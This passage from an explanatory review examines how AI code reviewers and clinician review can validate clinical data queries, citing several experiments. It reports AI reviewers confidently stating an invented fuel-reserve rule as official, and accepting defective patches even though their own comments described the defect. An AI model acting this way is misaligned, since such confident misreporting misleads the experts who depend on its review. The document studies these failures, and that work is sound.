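Suppose the model labeled ten similar changes as new lines, and clinicians reviewed them and counted nine as new lines. Then r is 10/12, the starting estimate is 0.17, and the chance of error is (1 + 4 × 0.17)/14, or about 12%. If a patient has two such changes, the chance that both labels are correct is 0.881 × 0.881, or about 78%. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest scores first, and the method recalculates all the scores after each round.

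The method also uses the scores to estimate the error left in the cohort. It adds up each unreviewed patient's chance of having at least one wrong decision and divides the total by the size of the whole cohort.

Oni and colleagues simulated the review on 100 samples of 100 patients, with seven patients per round. They measured how many patients clinicians had to review before no more than 5% of the cohort still had an error:

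| How the next patients were chosen | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest confidence reported by the model | 62.2% |
| Lowest score from clinicians' corrections | 44.6% |
| Only patients known to have an error | 29.8% |

The model's own confidence was a poor guide because it gave 96% of its decisions at least 8 out of 10.

The 44.6% is somewhat optimistic for real use because the researchers could see the true error and a hospital can't. A team that relied on the estimated error would stop later, after reviewing a median of 56% of patients. At that point the true remaining error was 2.1%, and it did not exceed 5% in any sample. The estimate erred on the cautious side, which is reassuring, but all the samples came from the same 136 patients and the researchers treated the clinicians' decisions as correct.

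Oni and colleagues say the method can also score the output of rule-based algorithms. But it only ranks patients already in the cohort. If an earlier selection condition dropped a patient, she has no score and no clinician will see her record, so a team would still need to check the excluded patients.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators mostly specify what validation must achieve and leave the method to the company. Finnemeyer and Phares describe a review of guidance from the American, British, European and Japanese regulators and from ICH, the international body that sets common standards for medicines. Programs must follow the analysis plan, and the company must be able to trace each result back through the code to the data, reproduce it and document the checks. The amount of checking should depend on the risk. ICH E6(R3), the international standard for running clinical trials, covers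 statistical programming separately from computer system validation.

According to Gamble and colleagues, the British regulator's 2012 guide is more specific and accepts methods such as independent programming, code review combined with detailed checks of output against raw data, and the use of previously validated code. None of these methods depends on who wrote the program, so a company presumably has to validate AI-drafted code at least as thoroughly as any other code.

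In January 2025 the US FDA published draft guidance on AI that supports decisions about drugs. As Finnemeyer and Phares summarise it, a company must define what the model is for, assess the risk, and plan how to show that the model is credible enough for that use. It is less clear how this applies to a model that only drafts a query, because people then check the query and run it without the model.

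Two other documents are less relevant than their titles suggest. The FDA's guidance on computer software assurance covers software for making medical devices and managing their quality. The EU's Annex 22, which the European Commission published as a draft for consultation in July 2025, covers AI used in making medicines. That draft rules out large language models for critical manufacturing uses and requires qualified staff to take responsibility for the models' output in other uses. Both Annex 22 and the FDA's AI guidance first appeared as drafts, so companies need to check the current versions.

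## Does adding an AI reviewer make expert review more reliable?

Double programming and chart review take up experts' time, whereas a language model can review code within minutes, for less than a cent to a few dollars. At the company that doubled its output, automated tools already review more changes than people do. An AI reviewer makes an expert's check more reliable if it catches errors she would have missed and she can tell which of its comments matter. Researchers have mostly measured what AI reviewers catch on their own, usually in ordinary software.

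### Sixty-five defects in astrophysics code

In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, Zhou (2026) tested an AI reviewer on scientific code. The pipeline's AI agents analyse data from a satellite that measures X-ray polarisation, and a model writes any new analysis tools they need. Each tool first goes through automatic checks, such as running its tests twice and searching its text for 35 phrases that tend to accompany invented results. GPT-5.6 Sol then compares the code with the instructions for the tool and accepts or rejects it. A person later decides whether an accepted tool joins the trusted collection.

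Zhou planted 65 defects, each in its own copy of the toolkit, and also submitted 69 changes with no planted defect:

| Kind of change | Submitted | Stopped by automatic checks | Rejected by AI reviewer | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values, with a banned phrase | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Invented values, without one | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong result that the tests expose | 4 | 4 | – | 0 |
| Wrong result that the tests miss | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
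| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden limits, such as a plausible fixed constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missing files or entries | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Defects designed to pass the automatic checks | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| All planted defects | 65 | 18 | 46 | 1 |
| No planted defect | 69 | 0 | 40 | 29 |

The automatic checks passed 47 defects, and the AI reviewer rejected 46 of them. It also rejected 40 of the 69 controls, a false alarm rate of 58%.

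The 15 wrong results that the tests missed are the defects most like a faulty selection condition. In one of them, the boundaries between groups of measurements are off by half a group's width, so some measurements land in the wrong group. The reviewer caught all 15, but Zhou took 11 of them from objections that the pipeline's AI reviewer had raised in earlier work, which gave it an advantage. It also rejected 35 of the other 36 defects, so those 11 don't explain its high catch rate. Zhou thought of the other 36, and a real draft may contain defects that Zhou didn't think of.

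The project also had a natural over-restrictive error, in which a faulty index dropped all the data from one of the satellite's three detectors. A person had written that code, and it was already a trusted part of the pipeline, so it never went through the checks on new tools. A person also reported the fault.

### What a pass or a rejection means

Suppose 10% of changes are defective and the AI reviewer performs as it did on Zhou's test. By the same arithmetic as for a human reviewer, 1,000 changes would give:

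| Verdict | Defective | Correct | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 2 | 378 | 0.6% |
| Rejection | 98 | 522 | 16% |

A pass is good evidence that a change has no defect, since it cuts the risk from 10% to about 0.6%. But the 0.6% figure depends heavily on one missed defect. The 95% Wilson interval for 46 catches out of 47 runs from 89% to nearly 100%, and at an 89% catch rate the risk after a pass would be about 3%. A rejection is much weaker evidence of a defect, since someone would have to examine 620 rejected changes to find 98 defective ones.

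Many of those 620 examinations would still be useful. Zhou found that most of the objections to controls were about real weaknesses, typically tests that didn't cover enough cases, which a programmer might want to know about. But a pharmacist who wants to know whether patients are missing from tonight's list would have to separate the objections about the list from those about the tests.

Objections can also block good work. When Zhou had Claude Sonnet 5 write the same tool ten times, three attempts produced nothing because an objection remained after five submissions.

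Zhou compared eight models from five companies as the reviewer. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 defect-free controls. The three GPT models caught the most defects but also raised the most false alarms, so part of their advantage may come from rejecting more code overall. They also changed their verdicts when they received the same defect-free code again. GPT-5.6 Sol missed only one defect and rejected it in two later runs, so the miss was partly due to chance.

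### Rules that the code doesn't reveal

GPT-5.6 Sol could read the instructions for each tool, but the reviewers tested by Zietsman (2026) had only the code. Zietsman ran three small experiments with five short Python functions each, planted one error in each function, and had each model review each function five times.

The first experiment used five textbook boundary errors, such as an off-by-one page number and a wrong leap-year rule, and Claude caught all of them in every run. In the second experiment, the code broke conventions of particular professions. Claude always noticed a maintenance alarm that required both of two limits when either should have triggered it, the same AND-for-OR fault as in the kidney query. But in all five runs it missed that a function estimated interest rates on a linear scale where bond traders use a logarithmic one. Each time, it raised a different concern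 and declared the function correct.

Four models took part in the third experiment, which used rules that are harder to infer from the code:

| Rule that the code breaks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Which diagnosis codes can come first | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
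| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Calculation of an electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Under the American coding guidelines, a patient's principal diagnosis can't be a code from V00 to Y99, the range that describes external causes of injury, such as a fall. All four models missed the error in all 20 reviews, although a hospital's own coding staff would presumably know the rule.

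The fuel function swapped the required reserves, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30 and piston aircraft 30 instead of 45. The mistake is plausible because a larger aircraft might seem to need a larger reserve. In all five runs, Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule and approved the code, so an expert who wanted a second opinion would have got a confident but wrong answer.

Most selection conditions belong with these conventions, even when the fault looks like a basic coding mistake. `age > 18` is correct for a hospital that wants patients aged 19 and over. A reviewer can only call it an error if she knows that 18-year-olds should be included, which she can't learn from the query. The same applies to the strict inequality in the eye-disease study.

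### Giving the AI reviewer a specification

Zietsman also wrote an executable specification for each function, consisting of a few test cases with required answers, like the boundary table for the kidney query. These specifications caught all 15 errors, including four that at least one model missed in all five of its reviews. But each specification targeted the planted error, and a real team has to choose its test cases before it knows what is wrong. The result shows that a test works when it covers the right case, but not how often a real team's tests would catch errors.

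A specification in plain English can also help the AI reviewer. In the first version of Zietsman's second experiment, comments in the code accidentally stated the correct conventions, and Claude simply compared the code with them. Zietsman removed those statements and repeated the test.

Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, tested two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 492 short AI-written programs, 258 of which contained natural errors that made them fail their tests. With a description of the task, GPT-4o correctly judged about 69% of the programs and Gemini about 64%. Without one, both did worse, and Gemini's share fell to about 56%. On 164 programs known to be correct, with descriptions, GPT-4o rejected 58% and Gemini a third.

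A hospital should therefore give the AI reviewer the specification as well as the SQL. The reviewer will still approve a query that follows a bad specification.

### Errors that two models share

A reviewing model helps most when it misses different errors from the model that wrote the code. If a model has learned from its training that jets need 45 minutes of reserve fuel, it will write that number into a program and then approve it in review. Two models trained on similar text may both use the same number.

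In Zietsman's third experiment, Claude and GPT-5.4 caught the same three of the five errors, so together they caught 60%. If their misses had been independent, we would expect them to catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). Gemini caught one more, and none of the four models caught the diagnosis error. Five functions chosen to be difficult can't give a general rate, but they show how little a second or third model may add.

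The Django experiment by Shen and colleagues allows a similar calculation with natural errors. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches, and Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort rejected 27. If their decisions had been independent, they would together have rejected about 42 patches, but they rejected only 34 because 22 were rejected by both. The patch under review explained far more of the variation in catches than the model and effort level did. Both models come from Anthropic, so models from different companies might overlap less.

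Many teams therefore use an AI reviewer from a different company. Zietsman argues that this may not be enough, because models from different companies can lack the same specialised rule, and because any reviewer without a specification is still checking the code against itself. The second reason is slightly overstated, since the models in these experiments caught several errors without a specification, using what they had learnt in training. It does hold for rules that were never published, such as one ward's habit of filing blood tests under another name.

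There is also some evidence that a model doesn't review its own company's code more leniently. In Zhou's trials, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected an average of 2.8 submissions per attempt whether another OpenAI model or GLM-5.3 had written the tool, and 2.2 when Claude Sonnet 5 had. This evidence is weak because there were only five or ten attempts per model, and a count of rejections can't show which errors the reviewer and the author both missed. The risk of shared errors was clear in the eye-disease study, where separate runs of one model kept producing the same wrong cohort.

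### Paying for more effort

Users of recent models can set how much work the model does before it answers. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review the same 90 Django patches at three settings:

| Model | Wrong patches rejected, of 55 (low / medium / high) | Correct patches rejected, of 35 (low / medium / high) | Mean cost at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 18 / 29 / 30 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 12 cents |
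| Sonnet 5.5 | 19 / 22 / 28 | 2 / 3 / 3 | 5 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 12 / 20 / 27 | 2 / 7 / 4 | under 1 cent |

Low effort is a poor choice for all three models. At that setting, Opus answered 18 of the 90 reviews without reasoning first, and it accepted the patch every time, including six wrong ones. Opus got nearly all of its improvement from medium effort, while Sonnet and Haiku gained much more from the step to high. Only the Opus comparison was registered in advance. No model caught more than 55% of the wrong patches at any setting, although some of those patches may count as wrong only because a test was too strict.

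The models' written comments often described defects in patches that the models accepted. The three models accepted a wrong patch in 290 reviews. The comments described the defect that made the patch wrong in 111 of these reviews, and part of it in another 64. Haiku at high effort accepted 28 wrong patches and described the defect in 16 of those reviews.

The models may have judged that the defect was unimportant or, perhaps correctly, that the bug report didn't require the behaviour. Models also did the classification, and no person checked it. Even so, an expert who sees only "accept" would miss a warning that the AI reviewer had written. In a clinical query, the expert is better placed than the model to decide whether leaving out the 18-year-olds matters.

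Opus also accepted wrong patches more often when it seemed to remember the official fix. For 38 of 67 issues, it could reproduce the whole missing part of the official fix from the bug report alone, which suggests that it had seen those fixes in training. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches on those 38 issues and 31% on the others. It may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, though the remembered issues could also have been harder to review.

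### Bugs that human reviewers let through

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test built from natural bugs. Its 1,000 review tasks come from 98 public software projects, and each contains one bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the project accepted the change, and people discovered the other half afterwards. An AI reviewer counts as catching a bug if one of its five most important comments describes it.

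The best model, Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, caught 47.7%. Opus 5 also caught 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which is a more useful figure for deciding whether to add an AI reviewer. Human and AI reviews together would have caught 82.1%, but this figure depends on the test's design. The researchers chose about equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught and missed, which fixed the human catch rate at about 50%. The combined figure is that 50% plus 64.2% of the other half.

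This is the best evidence that an AI reviewer can add to human review, but it has gaps that matter for data pipelines. The test includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, so it leaves out silent errors that nobody has found. It also doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and the researchers scored only whether one of them matched the known bug.

The models' catch rate fell by up to 25.5% on 800 tasks from two very large private code collections at one company. A reviewer could spot 46% of the bugs in the public projects from the changed lines alone, compared with 23% in the private ones, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop. Finding the other bugs required knowledge of the project, other files or a test run. A hospital pipeline probably resembles the private code, because its errors often depend on how local staff fill in a field.

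The AI reviewers seldom ran code, which is the most direct way to find such errors. Opus 5 did so in fewer than one in ten of its steps and mostly read and searched files. Some reviewers also treated misleading code comments as correct. Longer changes and those that mixed several kinds of file were harder for the AI reviewers, so a team should submit one selection condition at a time where it can. Instructions to explore more widely raised the catch rate by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more, while using several AI agents together raised it by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much.

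### Developers who started from an AI review

These combined figures assume that a person works as carefully as before and adds the AI reviewer's findings to her own. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested this assumption in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024). They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs. Between a fifth and a third of the problems were functional errors, and the rest concerned things like documentation and structure. They then collected 72 reviews from 29 professional developers, who worked alone in some reviews and started from a review by GPT-4 in others.

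GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers kept 89% of its comments. Yet their final reviews contained a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as the reviews by developers who worked alone. If the developers who used GPT-4 had kept its findings and found half of the remaining problems, they would have reached about 71%.

Developers who started from GPT-4's review seem to have searched less widely than those who worked alone. They commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484, and most of the 371 were lines GPT-4 had already pointed out. They reported more problems overall, but the additional ones were minor. They also took longer, an average of 56 minutes instead of 42, though this difference could be due to chance, and they were no more confident in their work.

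In a further set of reviews, the researchers gave developers a complete list of the planted problems and told them that an AI tool had produced it. The developers usually reported everything on the list but saved no time, because they had to check each comment.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI review only after the human reviewer has written their own. That seems sensible for clinicians too, because a clinician who has read that the date filter looks wrong may study the filter and never ask which patients are missing because of the dialysis test. The experiment had only 24 reviews in each condition. A current model would also supply a better starting list than GPT-4 did, which could make this narrowing of attention matter less or give reviewers more reason to stop looking.

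OpenAI had reported a more hopeful result in the same year. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise AI-written code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also invented some. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones. Removing false alarms in this way would be valuable with a reviewer as strict as Zhou's.

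### Explanations raise trust

An AI reviewer's explanations should help people decide when to believe it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people who knew some Python to accept or reject nine small code changes, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o. Participants sometimes saw only the recommendation, sometimes also the reasons for it, and sometimes also detailed explanations attached to particular lines.

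| What participants saw | Average trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 |
| Recommendation, reasons and line-by-line explanations | 3.99 |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant. The recommendation for a given change was the same in every condition, so the explanations raised trust without making the advice more accurate.

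People agreed with GPT-4o most often, in 89% of decisions, when they saw the reasons without the line-by-line explanations, although this wasn't the version they trusted most. Gao and colleagues suggest that the fuller explanations may have prompted some people to question the advice. A mistake in the random assignment could also account for part of the difference, because it paired some sets of changes with some versions more often than others. Agreement is useful only when the advice is right. Claude's invented fuel rule was also an explanation, and any reader it convinced would have accepted the error.

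### What might carry over to clinicians and scientists

None of these experiments tested clinicians or scientists reviewing code with an AI reviewer's help. Tufano and colleagues deliberately chose programs that needed no specialised knowledge, and Gao and colleagues chose basic algorithms. Compared with those participants, a clinician reviewing a query knows more about its subject but usually less about its code.

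This could make her a better partner for an AI reviewer than another programmer would be. Models caught the textbook errors, which a clinician could easily overlook in SQL, but they missed the diagnosis rule, which someone at the hospital would know. Zhou describes a similar case in physics. The AI agents found a strong link between polarisation and X-ray energy across several sources, but two of the observations looked more energetic than they were because the source is heavily absorbed. Zhou recognised the problem, but the agents didn't. An AI reviewer in a sister project did question the same combined result, so AI reviewers can sometimes catch this kind of problem too.

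A clinician has to judge the AI reviewer's objections, most of which are about code. If she can't tell whether a comment about brackets is right, she must either trust it or find a programmer. The study of marketing professionals suggests that translating the comment into plain language may not be enough.

An example patient would probably work better. In the Django experiment, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch included an input and its result, or a command that the reviewer had run. A hospital could require its AI reviewer to support each objection to the kidney query with an invented patient whom the query treats wrongly. The programmer would run the case to confirm the query's output, and the clinician would then only have to say whether, for example, an 18-year-old on drug X with an eGFR of 45 belongs on the list.

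The clinician still has to look for errors the AI reviewer can't detect. Suppose 100 drafts each contain one error. In 80, the code itself contains a clue to the error, and the AI reviewer catches 60 of those. The other 20 errors break a local rule, and the AI reviewer catches none of them. A clinician who catches 60% of each kind on her own would miss 32 of the 80 and 8 of the 20. If she relaxes because an AI reviewer has already checked the code, and her catch rate falls to 40%, together they miss 12 of each kind. The total number of missed errors falls from 40 to 24, but missed local-rule errors rise from 8 to 12.
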